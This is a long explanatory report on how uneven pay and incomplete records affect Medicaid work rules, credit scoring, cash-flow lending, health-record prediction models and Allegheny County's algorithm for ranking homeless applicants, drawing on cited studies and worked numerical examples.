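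Many states are struggling to get ready despite the delay, according to News From The States' *States struggle to impose new Medicaid work rules, even with 6-month reprieve* (2026). The experience of SNAP, the federal food programme, is a warning. The 2025 law also widened its work requirement, and participation fell by 14 percent between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which officials there blamed on the state's difficulty implementing the new requirements.

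The government projects that 2.3 million fewer people will be enrolled in Medicaid in the 2027 fiscal year, and more than 3 million fewer in later years, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Issues Interim Final Rule on Medicaid Work Requirements*. The law firm published its summary before the grace period, so the first figure is probably now too high.

### Arkansas and Georgia

Only two states ran earlier versions of the requirement. Arkansas began in June 2018 with adults aged 30 to 49, who had to report 80 hours of activity each month, at first only through a website. Anyone who missed three months lost coverage for the rest of the year. About 18,000 people had lost coverage by the end of 2018, and a federal judge stopped the program in March 2019.

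*Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states. It estimates that more than 95 percent of the people the work requirement targeted already met it or should have been exempt. In the affected age group, the uninsured share rose and employment did not change significantly. Many people hadn't heard of the requirement or were unsure whether it applied to them.

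These losses came mainly from reporting requirements, and the survey doesn't show how many people failed the test because of a month with too few hours. Data matching should prevent some of the losses this time, since people don't have to report information the state already has. It will help least where records are late or incomplete, which is more likely for people who often change employers.

Georgia's Pathways to Coverage, which started in July 2023 and is still running, offers Medicaid to adults below the poverty line who can show 80 hours of activity a month. About 4,300 people had enrolled after a year, compared with the state's forecast of around 25,000. Because Georgia was offering new coverage rather than removing existing coverage, its experience mostly shows how an hours test can keep people from getting in. This is relevant to the new rule, which is also stricter with applicants.

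### The case for the requirement

Supporters argue that people who can work or contribute should do so to receive public insurance, and that the requirement will save about $300 billion over ten years. Becker's *CMS finalizes framework for Medicaid work rules* quotes Mehmet Oz, who runs CMS, as saying that able-bodied people on Medicaid spend an average of 6.1 hours a day watching television or "just hanging out". CMS also argues that work brings income, social contact and better health. A federal health department study, summarised by the California Hospital Association, estimated that the requirement could lift up to 2.9 million people out of poverty, depending on factors such as whether jobs are available.

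Whether people should have to work for health cover is partly a question of values, which employment data can't settle. The Arkansas results count against the claim that the requirement will get more people into work, but they cover less than a year, so a slower effect is possible. CMS acknowledges that the link between work and health runs both ways, since healthier people find it easier to work. The studies it cites mostly attribute better health to stable employment and link unstable work to worse health.

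Someone with free time hasn't necessarily turned down work. Brookings found that 64 percent of low-income households with volatile income wanted more hours, as did 56 percent of those with stable income. An hours requirement can push people to look for work, but it can't make employers give part-time workers more shifts.

### How the two systems compound

When a manager cancels shifts in the last week of the month, the employer saves on wages. A worker on a just-in-time schedule loses the pay and may also miss the 80 hours, which puts her Medicaid coverage at risk. If she is 20 hours short, she has only a few days to make them up through community service. A second job would help, but many employers expect staff to stay available for late calls, and an on-call day when nobody calls probably adds nothing to her total.

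It is too early to know how often this will happen under the new Medicaid rule, but similar patterns have appeared in other programmes. Schneider and Harknett cite a study of child-care subsidies in New York and Illinois that found parents whose jobs required unexpected hours were significantly more likely to leave the programme. Another study they cite found that low-income households with more variable earnings were less likely to receive food assistance.

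Oregon and several cities, including New York, Chicago and Seattle, require employers to give workers more notice of their schedules or to pay them for late changes. But nine states restrict cities' power to pass such laws, according to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *The Connection Between Unpredictable Work Schedules and Meeting Basic Household Needs* (2021). They include Georgia, Arkansas and Iowa, which are also among the states quickest to adopt an hours test.

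Under Medicaid, a state can ask for one month per renewal and do no extra checks. Congress could open the six-month income average to everyone, so the shop assistant on $9 an hour would pass every time. A long average could delay help after a job loss in Britain, but under Medicaid it would extend cover. If someone earning $1,440 a month lost her job, her average would stay above $580 for three months. Nobody would lose out, because a person who failed the average could still pass on that month's hours or income.

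## Credit scoring: noisy records and uneven pay

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a loan. Lenders use it to decide whom to approve, and some US landlords, insurers and employers use it too. Statisticians fit the scoring model to past borrowers' records. France's benefit score counts changes in a household's circumstances directly, but a standard US credit score doesn't include income. Uneven pay affects it only indirectly, mainly through late payments and sparse borrowing records.

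### What the score rewards

Standard US credit scores predict whether a borrower will miss three monthly payments in a row within 24 months, according to *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021). The scores use five things from a person's credit file: past missed payments, the number of accounts, the length of the history, how much of the available credit the person uses, and the mix of loan types.

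Several credit-scoring factors reward regularity. Suppose a clerk and a stagehand each owe 100 a month. The clerk pays on time. The stagehand pays nothing in three slack months, then 200 in each of the next three. Both have paid 600 after six months, but the stagehand now has a credit record that shows a serious default. Older application scorecards, which lenders used to score loan forms, often also gave points for years at the same address and with the same employer. A seasonal worker who changed both every year lost those points even if she had never missed a payment.

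*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study from the US research nonprofit FinRegLab, cites a government estimate that 12.5 percent of US adults had no credit score in 2020, either because they had no credit file or because their file held too little information. The general models of FICO, a leading scoring company, require an account at least six months old and some activity in the past six months. Someone who stops borrowing during a lean year can therefore lose her score.

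### Less accurate scores for poorer applicants

Blattner and Nelson measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicts default for different groups of mortgage applicants. They linked the anonymised credit files of 50 million people, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and marketing data. They used these to estimate each person's income and whether the person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

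Nobody can directly check whether a rejected applicant would have defaulted on the mortgage, so the researchers looked at whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. Among approved applicants, falling behind on these debts was closely related to mortgage default.

The main measure of the score's accuracy was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen person who doesn't default as safer than a randomly chosen person who does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the lowest-income quarter than for everyone else.

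A better algorithm didn't fix this. The researchers built their own models from up to 219 facts in the credit files of about 365,000 applicants. The gaps hardly changed when they trained a separate model for each group or gave the smaller groups more weight.

About half of the gap in accuracy came from differences in people's credit files. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Past defaults also made the score less accurate, and low-income and minority applicants had more of them.

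Most of the other half concerned people with clean files, whose first default was harder to predict in the disadvantaged groups. Blattner and Nelson suggest that more volatile incomes may be one reason, since a sudden loss of pay can cause a default with no warning sign in the file, but their evidence is only suggestive. They didn't measure anyone's income volatility, so although the study shows that scores are less accurate for poor people, it doesn't show whether the same is true of people with uneven pay.

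### Why an accurate average isn't enough

A score can be right on average and still be noisy, meaning that it is often too high or too low for an individual's true risk. Suppose creditworthiness in a group averages 600 points, with a standard deviation of 50, and a lender wants to approve everyone whose true level is at least 620. One applicant's true level is 660, and her score equals that level plus a random error that averages zero.

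A careful lender won't take a noisy score at face value. It combines the score with the group average:

estimate = 600 + w × (score − 600)

The weight w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. A noisier score lowers w, so the lender treats the applicant more like an average member of the group.

| | Error with standard deviation 25 | Error with standard deviation 50 |
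|---|---|---|
| Weight on her score | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score she needs for approval | 625 | 640 |
| Chance that the lender rejects her | 8% | 34% |

Doubling the error makes a wrongful rejection four times as likely. Most of the increase comes from random error in her score, since her chance of rejection would be 24 percent even if the lender still required 625. The rest comes from the lender requiring a higher score to be cautious. The larger error also gets some riskier people approved, but in this example it lowers the whole group's approval rate from 33 to 29 percent because the cutoff is above the group's average.

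Blattner and Nelson estimated a more elaborate model of this kind for real mortgages. To find out how much lenders knew about applicants, they used the rise in loan approvals shortly before regulators examine banks' lending in poorer areas. The extra borrowers defaulted more often than other borrowers, by 1 to 6 percentage points depending on the group, which implies that lenders had some useful information about who would default.

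The standard deviation of the score's error was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. In a simulation that made the score equally precise for both groups, minority applicants' approval rate rose by 8 percentage points from about 35 percent, which closed about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of that gain came from fewer wrongful rejections.

Low-income applicants also had an approval rate of about 35 percent, compared with over 50 percent for people with higher incomes, but the same exercise raised their rate by only 0.8 percentage points. A more precise score helped some of them but also identified others whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The paper's main claim that equal precision would halve the disparities therefore holds for approvals of minority applicants but not of low-income ones. The low-income estimate is also less reliable because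 the lending exams had a weaker effect on loans to that group.

Errors can also compound. A wrongly rejected applicant doesn't get the loan that would have added to her credit file, so her next score may be just as noisy. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some people with fairly low scores and learn from who repays. Lenders would lose money on some of these loans but gain records they can't get any other way.

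### When volatility is a real risk

Lenders have a reasonable argument for caution about uneven pay, because bills arrive every month whether or not wages do. Suppose two workers each earn 3,000 a month on average and spend 2,600. Their monthly incomes are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 200 for the first and 800 for the second. Each worker falls short in any month when income is more than 400 below average. That is two standard deviations for the first worker, who falls short in about 2 percent of months, but only half a standard deviation for the second, who falls short in about 31 percent.

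The second worker's coefficient of variation is 0.27, below the 0.38 of the typical US family in the JPMorgan Chase Institute's bank data, so she isn't an extreme case. When she falls short, it is by about 510 on average, compared with about 75 for the first worker.

The calculation so far assumes that neither worker has savings. If the second worker has 1,200 in the bank, she can pay next month's bills unless her income drops below 1,400. That is two standard deviations below her mean, so her chance of being unable to pay is about 2 percent, the same as the steady worker's. A score that used her income volatility but not her savings would overstate that chance more than thirteenfold.

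Savings can run out, though, so the result for a whole year is less comforting. The last column of this table assumes that each month's income is independent of the previous month's and that she saves whatever is left over.

| Worker | Can't pay next month | Can't pay at some point in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 200, no savings | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation 800, no savings | 31% | 47% |
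| Standard deviation 800, savings of 1,200 | 2% | 12% |
| Standard deviation 800, savings of 2,600 | Under 0.1% | 2% |

With one month's expenses saved, the worker with uneven pay is about as safe over the year as the worker with steady pay and no savings. In practice she would probably need more, because bad months tend to cluster. In Ganong and colleagues' payroll data, a little over half of a deviation in hourly pay carries over to the next month. She might, however, cut her spending, or pay the loan first and delay another bill. So volatility adds risk, but how much depends on her savings and on how far her usual income exceeds her expenses.

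### Better data before a different model

A lender that knows how much the second worker's pay varies, but not how much she has saved, can't tell her apart from someone with the same pay and no savings. If half of such workers have savings of 1,200 and half have none, the lender's best estimate for everyone is a risk of about 17 percent next month, which is far too high for those with savings and far too low for those without. Knowing each worker's bank balance would improve the estimates, but records on another million similar workers would not.

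Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a general account of this problem. They split a model's average error for each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is irreducible error, while bias and variance together make up learning error. Bias here means the error from a model too simple or constrained to fit the real pattern, not prejudice. Variance is the error that comes from a model's predictions depending on which sample it was trained on.

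A more flexible model can reduce bias and more examples can reduce variance, but only new facts about each person can reduce noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, a developer can equalize their expected error only by adding new facts or by adding bias or variance, which makes the predictions worse than the best available. They therefore recommend checking whether better data would help before constraining the model.

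In one experiment, researchers used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40 percent, but the researchers estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41 percent of the high-earning women and 16 percent of the high-earning men, which suggested collecting more detailed data on types of management jobs.

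Blattner and Nelson's tests fit this scheme. Using separate models for each group should have reduced bias, and giving smaller groups extra weight should have helped if the model was neglecting them. Neither narrowed the gap, which suggests that it comes from the information in the credit files. Adding information does not always help, though, since the gap stayed the same when the researchers added records of payday loans.

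Chen and colleagues assume that new examples come from the same population as the old ones, and leave populations that change over time to future research. For someone whose income pattern keeps changing, last year's bank balance may be as misleading as last year's pay.

### Lending on bank-account data

Cash-flow underwriting means judging a loan application partly from the deposits, payments and balances in the applicant's bank account. It can show a lender both an applicant's uneven pay and their savings. Zhao and Cochran tested it on about 425,000 new credit accounts that US consumers opened between April 2018 and March 2019. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One helped fund the study.

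The researchers trained models with and without bank data to predict default within 12 months. Some models used logistic regression, the method behind the French benefit score, and others used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

Adding bank data to credit-file data improved predictions slightly, raising the AUC from 0.865 to 0.868 for logistic regression and from 0.883 to 0.885 for XGBoost. Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost helped more. A model that used only bank data reached 0.799, well below the ordinary credit score's 0.866. Such a model might still be useful for people with no credit history, but the sample included too few of them to test this.

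FinRegLab (2025) announced that machine learning and bank cash-flow data could expand access to credit without increasing lenders' default risk. Together, the two raised approvals overall. For lenders that accepted a default risk of 3 or 5 percent, they also raised approvals of people with low to moderate incomes, whom the study defined as those with deposits of $51,000 or less over the previous year. But the gain for this group came from machine learning, and adding bank data reduced it. The next table shows the effect of bank data alone by comparing approval rates under an ordinary credit score with those under a logistic regression that combined the score with bank data.

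| Highest default risk the lender accepts | Low to moderate incomes | Higher incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 41.4% → 38.2% | 69.7% → 71.5% |
| 5% | 54.4% → 50.1% | 79.4% → 80.6% |
| 7% | 63.5% → 59.4% | 84.9% → 85.9% |

Zhao and Cochran compared four pairs of models at three cutoffs. In all twelve comparisons, adding bank data lowered approvals for the lower-income group, though in one case by less than a tenth of a point. The drop was smallest when XGBoost used the full credit file.

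They see a benefit in this, because lenders also approved fewer people who went on to default, and a default can bring debt collectors and years of poor credit. By a rough calculation from their figures, about 50 of every 1,000 lower-income applicants would default at the sample's rate. At the 7 percent cutoff, adding bank data to the score means about 42 fewer approvals, about three of which would have ended in default. The other 39 or so people would have got through the first year without defaulting, so the greater caution falls mostly on people who would have repaid. The lender is still following its own rule, since three in 42 is close to 7 percent.

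With XGBoost and the full credit file, adding bank data raised the approval rate for applicants with recent serious credit problems from 13.1 to 15 percent at the 3 percent cutoff. A seasonal worker who missed payments last winter but has since rebuilt her savings could be among the additional people approved. Lenders also approved more people in this group who later defaulted.

### Do volatility variables help or exclude?

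The logistic regressions with bank data typically used 10 to 20 facts about such things as low balances, recent spending and the "stability of cash inflows". Zhao and Cochran don't say how much the stability measure alone changed anyone's chances of approval. They break down approvals by credit history, income and race, but not by income volatility, and they don't report separate results for gig or seasonal workers. The drop in approvals for lower-income people could have come from low balances rather than unstable inflows.

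The study also left out many of the people whose pay is most uneven. According to Zhao and Cochran's technical appendix, each person needed a main checking account with six months of unbroken history and, in every 31-day window, at least two deposits, five payments and $500 in total payments. The study dropped 31 percent of the original cases because they lacked such an account, mostly because the history was too short. A stagehand with only one deposit in a slow month would be excluded, however much she earned over the year.

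The definition of regular income raises a similar problem. The researchers counted deposits as recurring if they came weekly, fortnightly or monthly and were for the same amount or from the same source. A performer paid after each show may have a dependable yearly income, most of which wouldn't count as recurring. The models could also use broader measures, including total deposits, so the data still included her income.

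A model's decisions also depend on how it combines facts. A simple logistic regression adds the same penalty for volatility to everyone's log odds, whatever their savings. A separate bonus for a high balance can offset some of this penalty, but unless a developer adds a term for the combination, the model can't learn that volatility matters much less once someone has a month's expenses in the bank. XGBoost can find such combinations by itself. With credit files and bank data, it approved 42 percent of lower-income applicants at the 3 percent cutoff, compared with 38.5 percent for logistic regression, and it approved slightly fewer of the defaulters. That fits the argument about savings, although many other combinations could have produced the same gain.

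Even in a model that includes savings, the standard deviation of income is a crude measure, because a new hairdresser whose pay rose every month would look more volatile than a worker whose pay had fallen slightly. Separate measures of falls in income and of the lowest recent balance would be more useful to a lender.

Evidence from small businesses, whose revenue is often uneven, is more encouraging. *Sharpening the Focus* (Howell and Matsumoto, 2025), a study conducted with FinRegLab, covers more than 38,000 loans from two online lenders and includes the standard deviations of deposits and balances in its models. According to FinRegLab, many of the gains in poorer areas seemed to come from business owners with low credit scores, and not from anything specific to the area. NBER's *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit* reports that cash-flow data, including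 balance volatility, improved default predictions most for younger owners, whose personal credit scores are noisier. These results suggest that volatility data can be useful when the usual score is based on little information. But both studies concern firms, and neither isolates the effect of the volatility measures.

### Mortgage rules and vendors' claims

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders, no longer set a minimum credit score in their automated underwriting, according to the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group. The group objects to a related policy that lets lenders choose which credit-scoring company's score to submit, because they could pick the one that hides the most risk. Without a minimum, someone whose score fell during a bad winter is no longer automatically refused for that alone. The rest of the application,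 including how the lender measures income, then matters more.

That measurement is difficult when pay is uneven. Mortgage lenders usually compare monthly debt payments with monthly income. The consultancy TCS says they accept a ratio of up to 43 percent but prefer less than 40 percent for gig workers. On an income of 3,000 a month, the lower limit reduces the largest acceptable debt payment from 1,290 to 1,200. Which months the lender counts can matter far more. For the stagehand who earns 3,200 in busy months and 800 in slack ones, a debt payment of 800 is 25 percent of a busy month's income, 40 percent of the yearly average and all of a slack month's pay. TCS also says lenders often have no standard way to assess such income, so two lenders could reach opposite decisions about the same person.

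Companies that sell data and software are more confident. Experian's *Leveraging cash flow data across diverse borrowers* (2025) lists gig workers and freelancers with fluctuating income among the borrowers cash-flow data can help. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *AI Rewrites Lending for Borrowers FICO Scores Miss*, says that AI helps lenders distinguish a temporary disruption from a lasting problem. Both claims are plausible, since a bank record can show whether deposits have recovered after a bad month. But Zhao and Cochran's results for lower-income applicants are a reason to ask for figures. A lender could sort past applicants by income volatility and savings, then compare approvals and defaults in each group with and without the bank data. It would also have to lend to some applicants its model would normally reject, to learn how many of them repay.

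## Health and housing predictions from records with gaps

Many hospitals use machine learning models to predict which patients will get worse, and some local governments use them to decide which homeless people to house first. The models draw on records that staff kept for other reasons, such as treating patients or billing insurers. People who move often or lose their insurance tend to have thin records, much as people who borrow little have thin credit files. A gap in a medical record is harder to interpret than a thin credit file, because it can mean that someone was well or that they were ill and couldn't get care.

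### How a medical record gets its gaps

A patient's hospital record grows only if the patient seeks care, can pay for it (in the US, usually through insurance) and goes to a provider that uses the same record. A clinician then has to write down a diagnosis or order a test.

Suppose a woman with asthma has an attack in March, and her usual clinic treats it. She moves across the city in May and loses her Medicaid coverage in June. A hospital treats her second attack in August, and she gets through a third at home in October with a borrowed inhaler. In November, the clinic's record still shows only the March attack, so a model built on the assumption that the record is complete will count her as having gone eight months without one.

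In *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017) warn that data from a single site can miss critical events because patients use several institutions. Interrupted insurance also leaves gaps in records, and the new Medicaid hours test could make such interruptions more common.

Researchers can avoid the gaps by studying only patients with plenty of data, but this creates another bias. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A study that requires a full record therefore selects mostly sick people who get regular care, and leaves out healthy people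 and sick people who rarely see a doctor.

### When a gap carries information

Informative missingness means that gaps in a record carry information because the reason for a gap is related to the person's situation. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how strong this effect can be. They studied 272 common types of laboratory test and three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year.

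For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was, on its own, associated with the patient's chance of survival. The researchers also compared the results of 174 tests with their timing, such as the hour of the order and the time since the previous one. For 118 of them, the timing predicted survival more accurately than the result.

Hospital routines explain much of this. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A test at another hour often means someone was worried about the patient. The review also describes researchers who interpreted a daily rise and fall in critically ill patients' blood sugar as a biological rhythm, when part of the pattern came from staff testing the sicker patients more often.

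A model can therefore become more accurate by learning from gaps, but it learns what a gap usually means. Suppose 1,000 patients have had no visits for a year. 900 are healthy and have a 2 percent chance of an emergency admission in the next year. The other 100 have lost their insurance and have a 12 percent chance. Together they will have about 30 admissions, so a model that uses only the gap predicts a 3 percent risk for everyone. This is right on average and slightly too high for the healthy patients, but it is a quarter of the true risk for the uninsured. As with savings in credit scoring, the model needs another fact about each person, in this case when their insurance ended.

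### Thin evidence on unstable lives

The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* summarises a study by Juhn and colleagues (2022) that connects incomplete records with worse predictions for children with asthma. The study examined two machine learning models for predicting asthma attacks over the next year among patients at a primary care practice in Minnesota. The researchers estimated each family's socioeconomic status from the value and size of its home.

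Researchers measured a model's errors in predicting children's asthma attacks by averaging two rates: the share of children who had an attack but were not flagged, and the share who had no attack but were flagged. This average was 35 percent higher for children in the lowest quarter of the housing index than for the rest. The poorer children's records were also less complete, with asthma severity missing for 41 percent of them, compared with 24 percent of the others.

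Only 15 of the 113 children in the test group were in the lowest quarter, and eight of them had an attack. With so few children, one different prediction would have changed the error rate for that quarter by six or seven percentage points. Incomplete records are a plausible cause of the gap, but the study didn't fill in the missing facts to see whether the errors went away. The housing index also requires an address that matches a property record, and the researchers couldn't calculate it for 15 of the 246 children in the training and test groups.

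Other results in the review are mixed. Gregory and colleagues found that a method for identifying patients' social needs from their records worked poorly for non-White and Hispanic patients, while Grant and colleagues found no meaningful racial or ethnic differences in a similar model. A more recent study of dementia prediction, *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, tests for differences by sex and area deprivation. Area deprivation does not measure housing instability, since someone can live in a poor neighbourhood for forty years with the same doctor.

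Researchers seldom report a model's accuracy separately for patients who have moved repeatedly, lost their insurance or used several unconnected hospitals. This is also true of models pretrained on huge numbers of patient histories and then adapted to particular predictions. These models might make more accurate predictions from uneven histories, because they can learn from the order of events and the time between them. But their training data have the same gaps, so they could also learn that people who disappear from the record are usually fine. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is larger.

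### Sleep trackers and night work

Devices that measure sleep can leave similar gaps for people who work irregular hours. A wrist tracker estimates sleep from movement and heart rate, and its software determines which periods of stillness count. Suppose a nurse finishes a night shift, sleeps from 9am to 2pm and naps from 7pm to 8.30pm, for a total of six and a half hours. Software that reports only the longest sleep of the day would record five hours, and software that counts only sleep between 8pm and 10am would record an hour and a half.

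Trackers can also record someone as asleep who is lying awake after a shift, because that person hardly moves. There is too little evidence on daytime sleep to give a general figure for how much these devices miss. An employer that wanted to use them to judge fatigue would first need to test the exact device and software on its own night workers.

### How Allegheny County ranks homeless people

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far fewer places in long-term housing programmes than people who qualify for them. In 2019, staff assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, and about 800 places became free. Since August 2020, the county has ranked applicants with a learned model called the Allegheny Housing Assessment. Its current version dates from August 2025, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains how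 it works:

1. Staff confirm that the person is homeless and check whether they qualify for places reserved for groups such as veterans.
2. A program collects the person's history from the county's data warehouse. This includes shelter stays, criminal charges, time in jail, medical and psychiatric care, child-welfare cases, benefits, age and sex.
3. Four models estimate the chance that, without housing, the person will have a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, at least four emergency-room visits, or a shelter stay or contact with a street outreach team in the next 12 months.
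4. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20, which the program converts into points. Homelessness can add up to 15 points and each of the other outcomes up to five, so homelessness counts for half of the total.
5. The program turns the total into a final score from 1 to 10, where 10 means the highest risk. Staff use it, together with the eligibility rules, to decide who gets the next place.

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) states that the model doesn't use race, but the county's methodology report lists race among the facts the developers considered.

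The developers trained the models on 18,008 assessments from 2016 to 2024, leaving out people who had received housing. For the two health outcomes, they also dropped the 24 percent of assessments in which the person wasn't on Medicaid that year. The county would have no bills for those people's hospital visits, so the training data would have wrongly shown that they had none. Excluding them was sensible, but the data may still be missing visits that people insured for only part of the year made in uninsured months.

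### The questionnaire it replaced

Before 2020, the county used the VI-SPDAT, an interview that many US homelessness services adopted. It is a fixed rule that gives set points for each answer. The interview could take 45 minutes and included questions about drug use, self-harm and exchanging sex for money. *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2020), by the university team that built the new tool, argues that people in a crisis may not remember such things or want to disclose them. Many people had told interviewers that they hadn't been in jail when county records showed that they had.

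*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found the VI-SPDAT poorly validated and racially biased. In Allegheny County, Black applicants averaged 7.5 on its 16-point scale and white applicants 8.4, whereas the new tool would have given the two groups similar scores. The organisations behind the VI-SPDAT announced in December 2020 that they would phase it out.

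The next table compares the tools by AUC, the measure from credit scoring where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The last column is for a backup questionnaire that staff use when someone has little local history.

| Outcome within a year | Share of people | VI-SPDAT | Allegheny tool | Backup questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric hospital stay | 12% | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Jail booking | 16% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
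| Four or more emergency-room visits | 24% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Shelter stay or outreach contact | 32% | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The VI-SPDAT barely predicted further homelessness. Of the 10 percent of people with the highest scores, 31 percent returned to a shelter or had contact with an outreach team, about the same as the average for everyone. The comparison favours the new tool, because its developers trained it on exactly these outcomes. Even so, the new tool's earlier version reached only 0.54 for homelessness, and the county acknowledges that before the 2025 update the tool wasn't effectively prioritising the people at highest risk of homelessness.

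The questionnaire had one advantage for people with irregular lives because it didn't depend on local records. Someone who had arrived the week before could answer it as fully as a lifelong resident, and people's answers could include recent changes that no agency had recorded.

### What happens to newcomers

The Allegheny tool has a data-quality indicator to identify people with too little history. For a single adult, it is 1 if the county created the person's identification number at least 90 days ago and 0 otherwise. This measures the age of the number, not the amount of information attached to it. A man who had one contact with a county agency ten years ago, moved away and came back last month would score 1.

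Staff must therefore also use the backup questionnaire for anyone who moved to the county in the last 90 days, hasn't lived there consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. Its questions are reworded from the VI-SPDAT, and developers fitted their weights to past cases. The person's final score is the higher of the two results.

In 2020, the developers expected to need the backup in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and the county now estimates that about 5 percent of people lack enough data. But Cheng and colleagues found that staff had used the backup in 399 of 2,219 assessments of single adults (18 percent) between the launch and March 2022. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, because staff sometimes use the backup for people who have enough data on paper. One of the staff's main reasons for using it was that the person hadn't lived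 consistently in the county.

The two scores were unrelated among people who took the questionnaire (correlation −0.02), so at least one must be a poor guide to their risk. Using the higher score gives newcomers some protection. If two unrelated scores were each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, the higher would average 7.15, compared with 5.5 for a single score, and the chance of a 9 or 10 would rise from 20 to 36 percent. But much of that extra priority would go to people at random.

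The 2025 update made this worse in one respect, because homelessness now makes up half of the main score and the developers built the backup questionnaire to predict only the other three outcomes. Its AUC for homelessness is 0.55. Its higher AUCs for the other outcomes don't show that it is better than the current tool. They match those in the 2020 report, which came from all 5,059 assessments in the sample, apparently including the ones used for training.

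### Who got a place

In a simulation of 415 places for single people, the developers found that 239 would go to different people under the new tool than under the VI-SPDAT. Black applicants would gain 76 places, and people with long histories of homelessness would lose 56.

Actual placements changed less. Cheng and colleagues counted applicants as served if a housing programme enrolled them, which doesn't guarantee a home. After the tool was introduced, enrolment rose from 14.5 to 19.5 percent for Black applicants and from 17.6 to 23.3 percent for white applicants, so the gap remained. The gap was not significant among people whose priority came from the main tool, but among those who took the backup questionnaire, programmes enrolled 30 percent of white applicants and 15 percent of Black applicants.

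White applicants were about twice as likely to take the questionnaire, largely because their county records were thinner. By a rough calculation from these figures, programmes enrolled about 25 percent of people who took the questionnaire and 21 percent of everyone assessed, so a thin record didn't always put someone at a disadvantage. Differences in eligibility also explain part of the racial gap, and the pandemic changed housing policy during the same period. One of the researchers had led the tool's development, although the findings don't especially favour it.

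Within the questionnaire group, applicants with the best data-quality indicator had about twice the odds of enrolment of those with the worst, even after adjusting for their score, eligibility and the date. This is a more direct sign of trouble for newcomers, though with only 371 cases the true ratio could be anywhere from just over one to about four. A waiting-list rule may be part of the reason. Staff try to contact each person every 45 days and remove anyone they can't reach who isn't in a shelter or an outreach programme, so someone who keeps changing phones or sleeping places can lose their position whatever their score.

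### When the outcome is missing too

Gaps also affect the outcomes the model learns to predict. The county has records of bookings at its own jail and stays in local shelters, but not of someone sleeping on a cousin's floor or entering a shelter in another state.

Suppose 100 settled residents and 100 people who move between counties apply for housing, and 40 in each group become homeless again. The county records 35 of these cases among the settled residents but only 15 among the movers, because the other 25 movers are elsewhere. A model trained on these records will predict less than half the risk for movers, even though the true risks are equal.

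The original developers knew about this problem. About 85 percent of people who were not offered supportive housing or rapid rehousing had no further recorded contact with the homelessness system within a year, but the developers could not tell how many had found a home. They tried to predict future homelessness but abandoned the attempt, partly because the people those models ranked highest seemed no more likely than others to die. That evidence was weak because there were few deaths and only people who survived could have repeated shelter stays.

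The county had good reasons to reverse this decision in 2025. The programmes are meant to end homelessness, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* argues that housing people who would soon have left a shelter anyway does less to reduce homelessness. The new version also identifies people at risk of death about as well as the old one did. But half of the score now depends on an outcome that the county sees only when people use its services.

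The change also favours men, who are more likely to appear in shelter and outreach records. Among single people with a score of 10, the share of women fell from 30 to 23 percent. According to the developers' summary, Eticas' *Algorithmic Audit of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (2020), an outside audit done before the launch, had already found women slightly under-protected. The summary lists checks by race, sex, age and disability, but none for people who had recently moved to the county.

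People who work with such a tool describe the same weakness. For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues interviewed four county workers, five service providers and 12 people who had been homeless. They gave the tool a pseudonym, but their description matches Allegheny's. One worker said that "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need" and described a person who visits the emergency room every week, then stops after moving into a tent. The person's recent record looks better even though their health has probably got worse.

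Others mentioned free clinics that keep no medical records, and young people who are newly homeless and have no history on record. One woman had first needed help as a former foster child without family support, but now needed it because she was too ill to work, so her old records were a poor guide to her current problems. Twenty-one interviews can't show how often such errors happen, but they identify groups the county could check.

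### Better use of incomplete records

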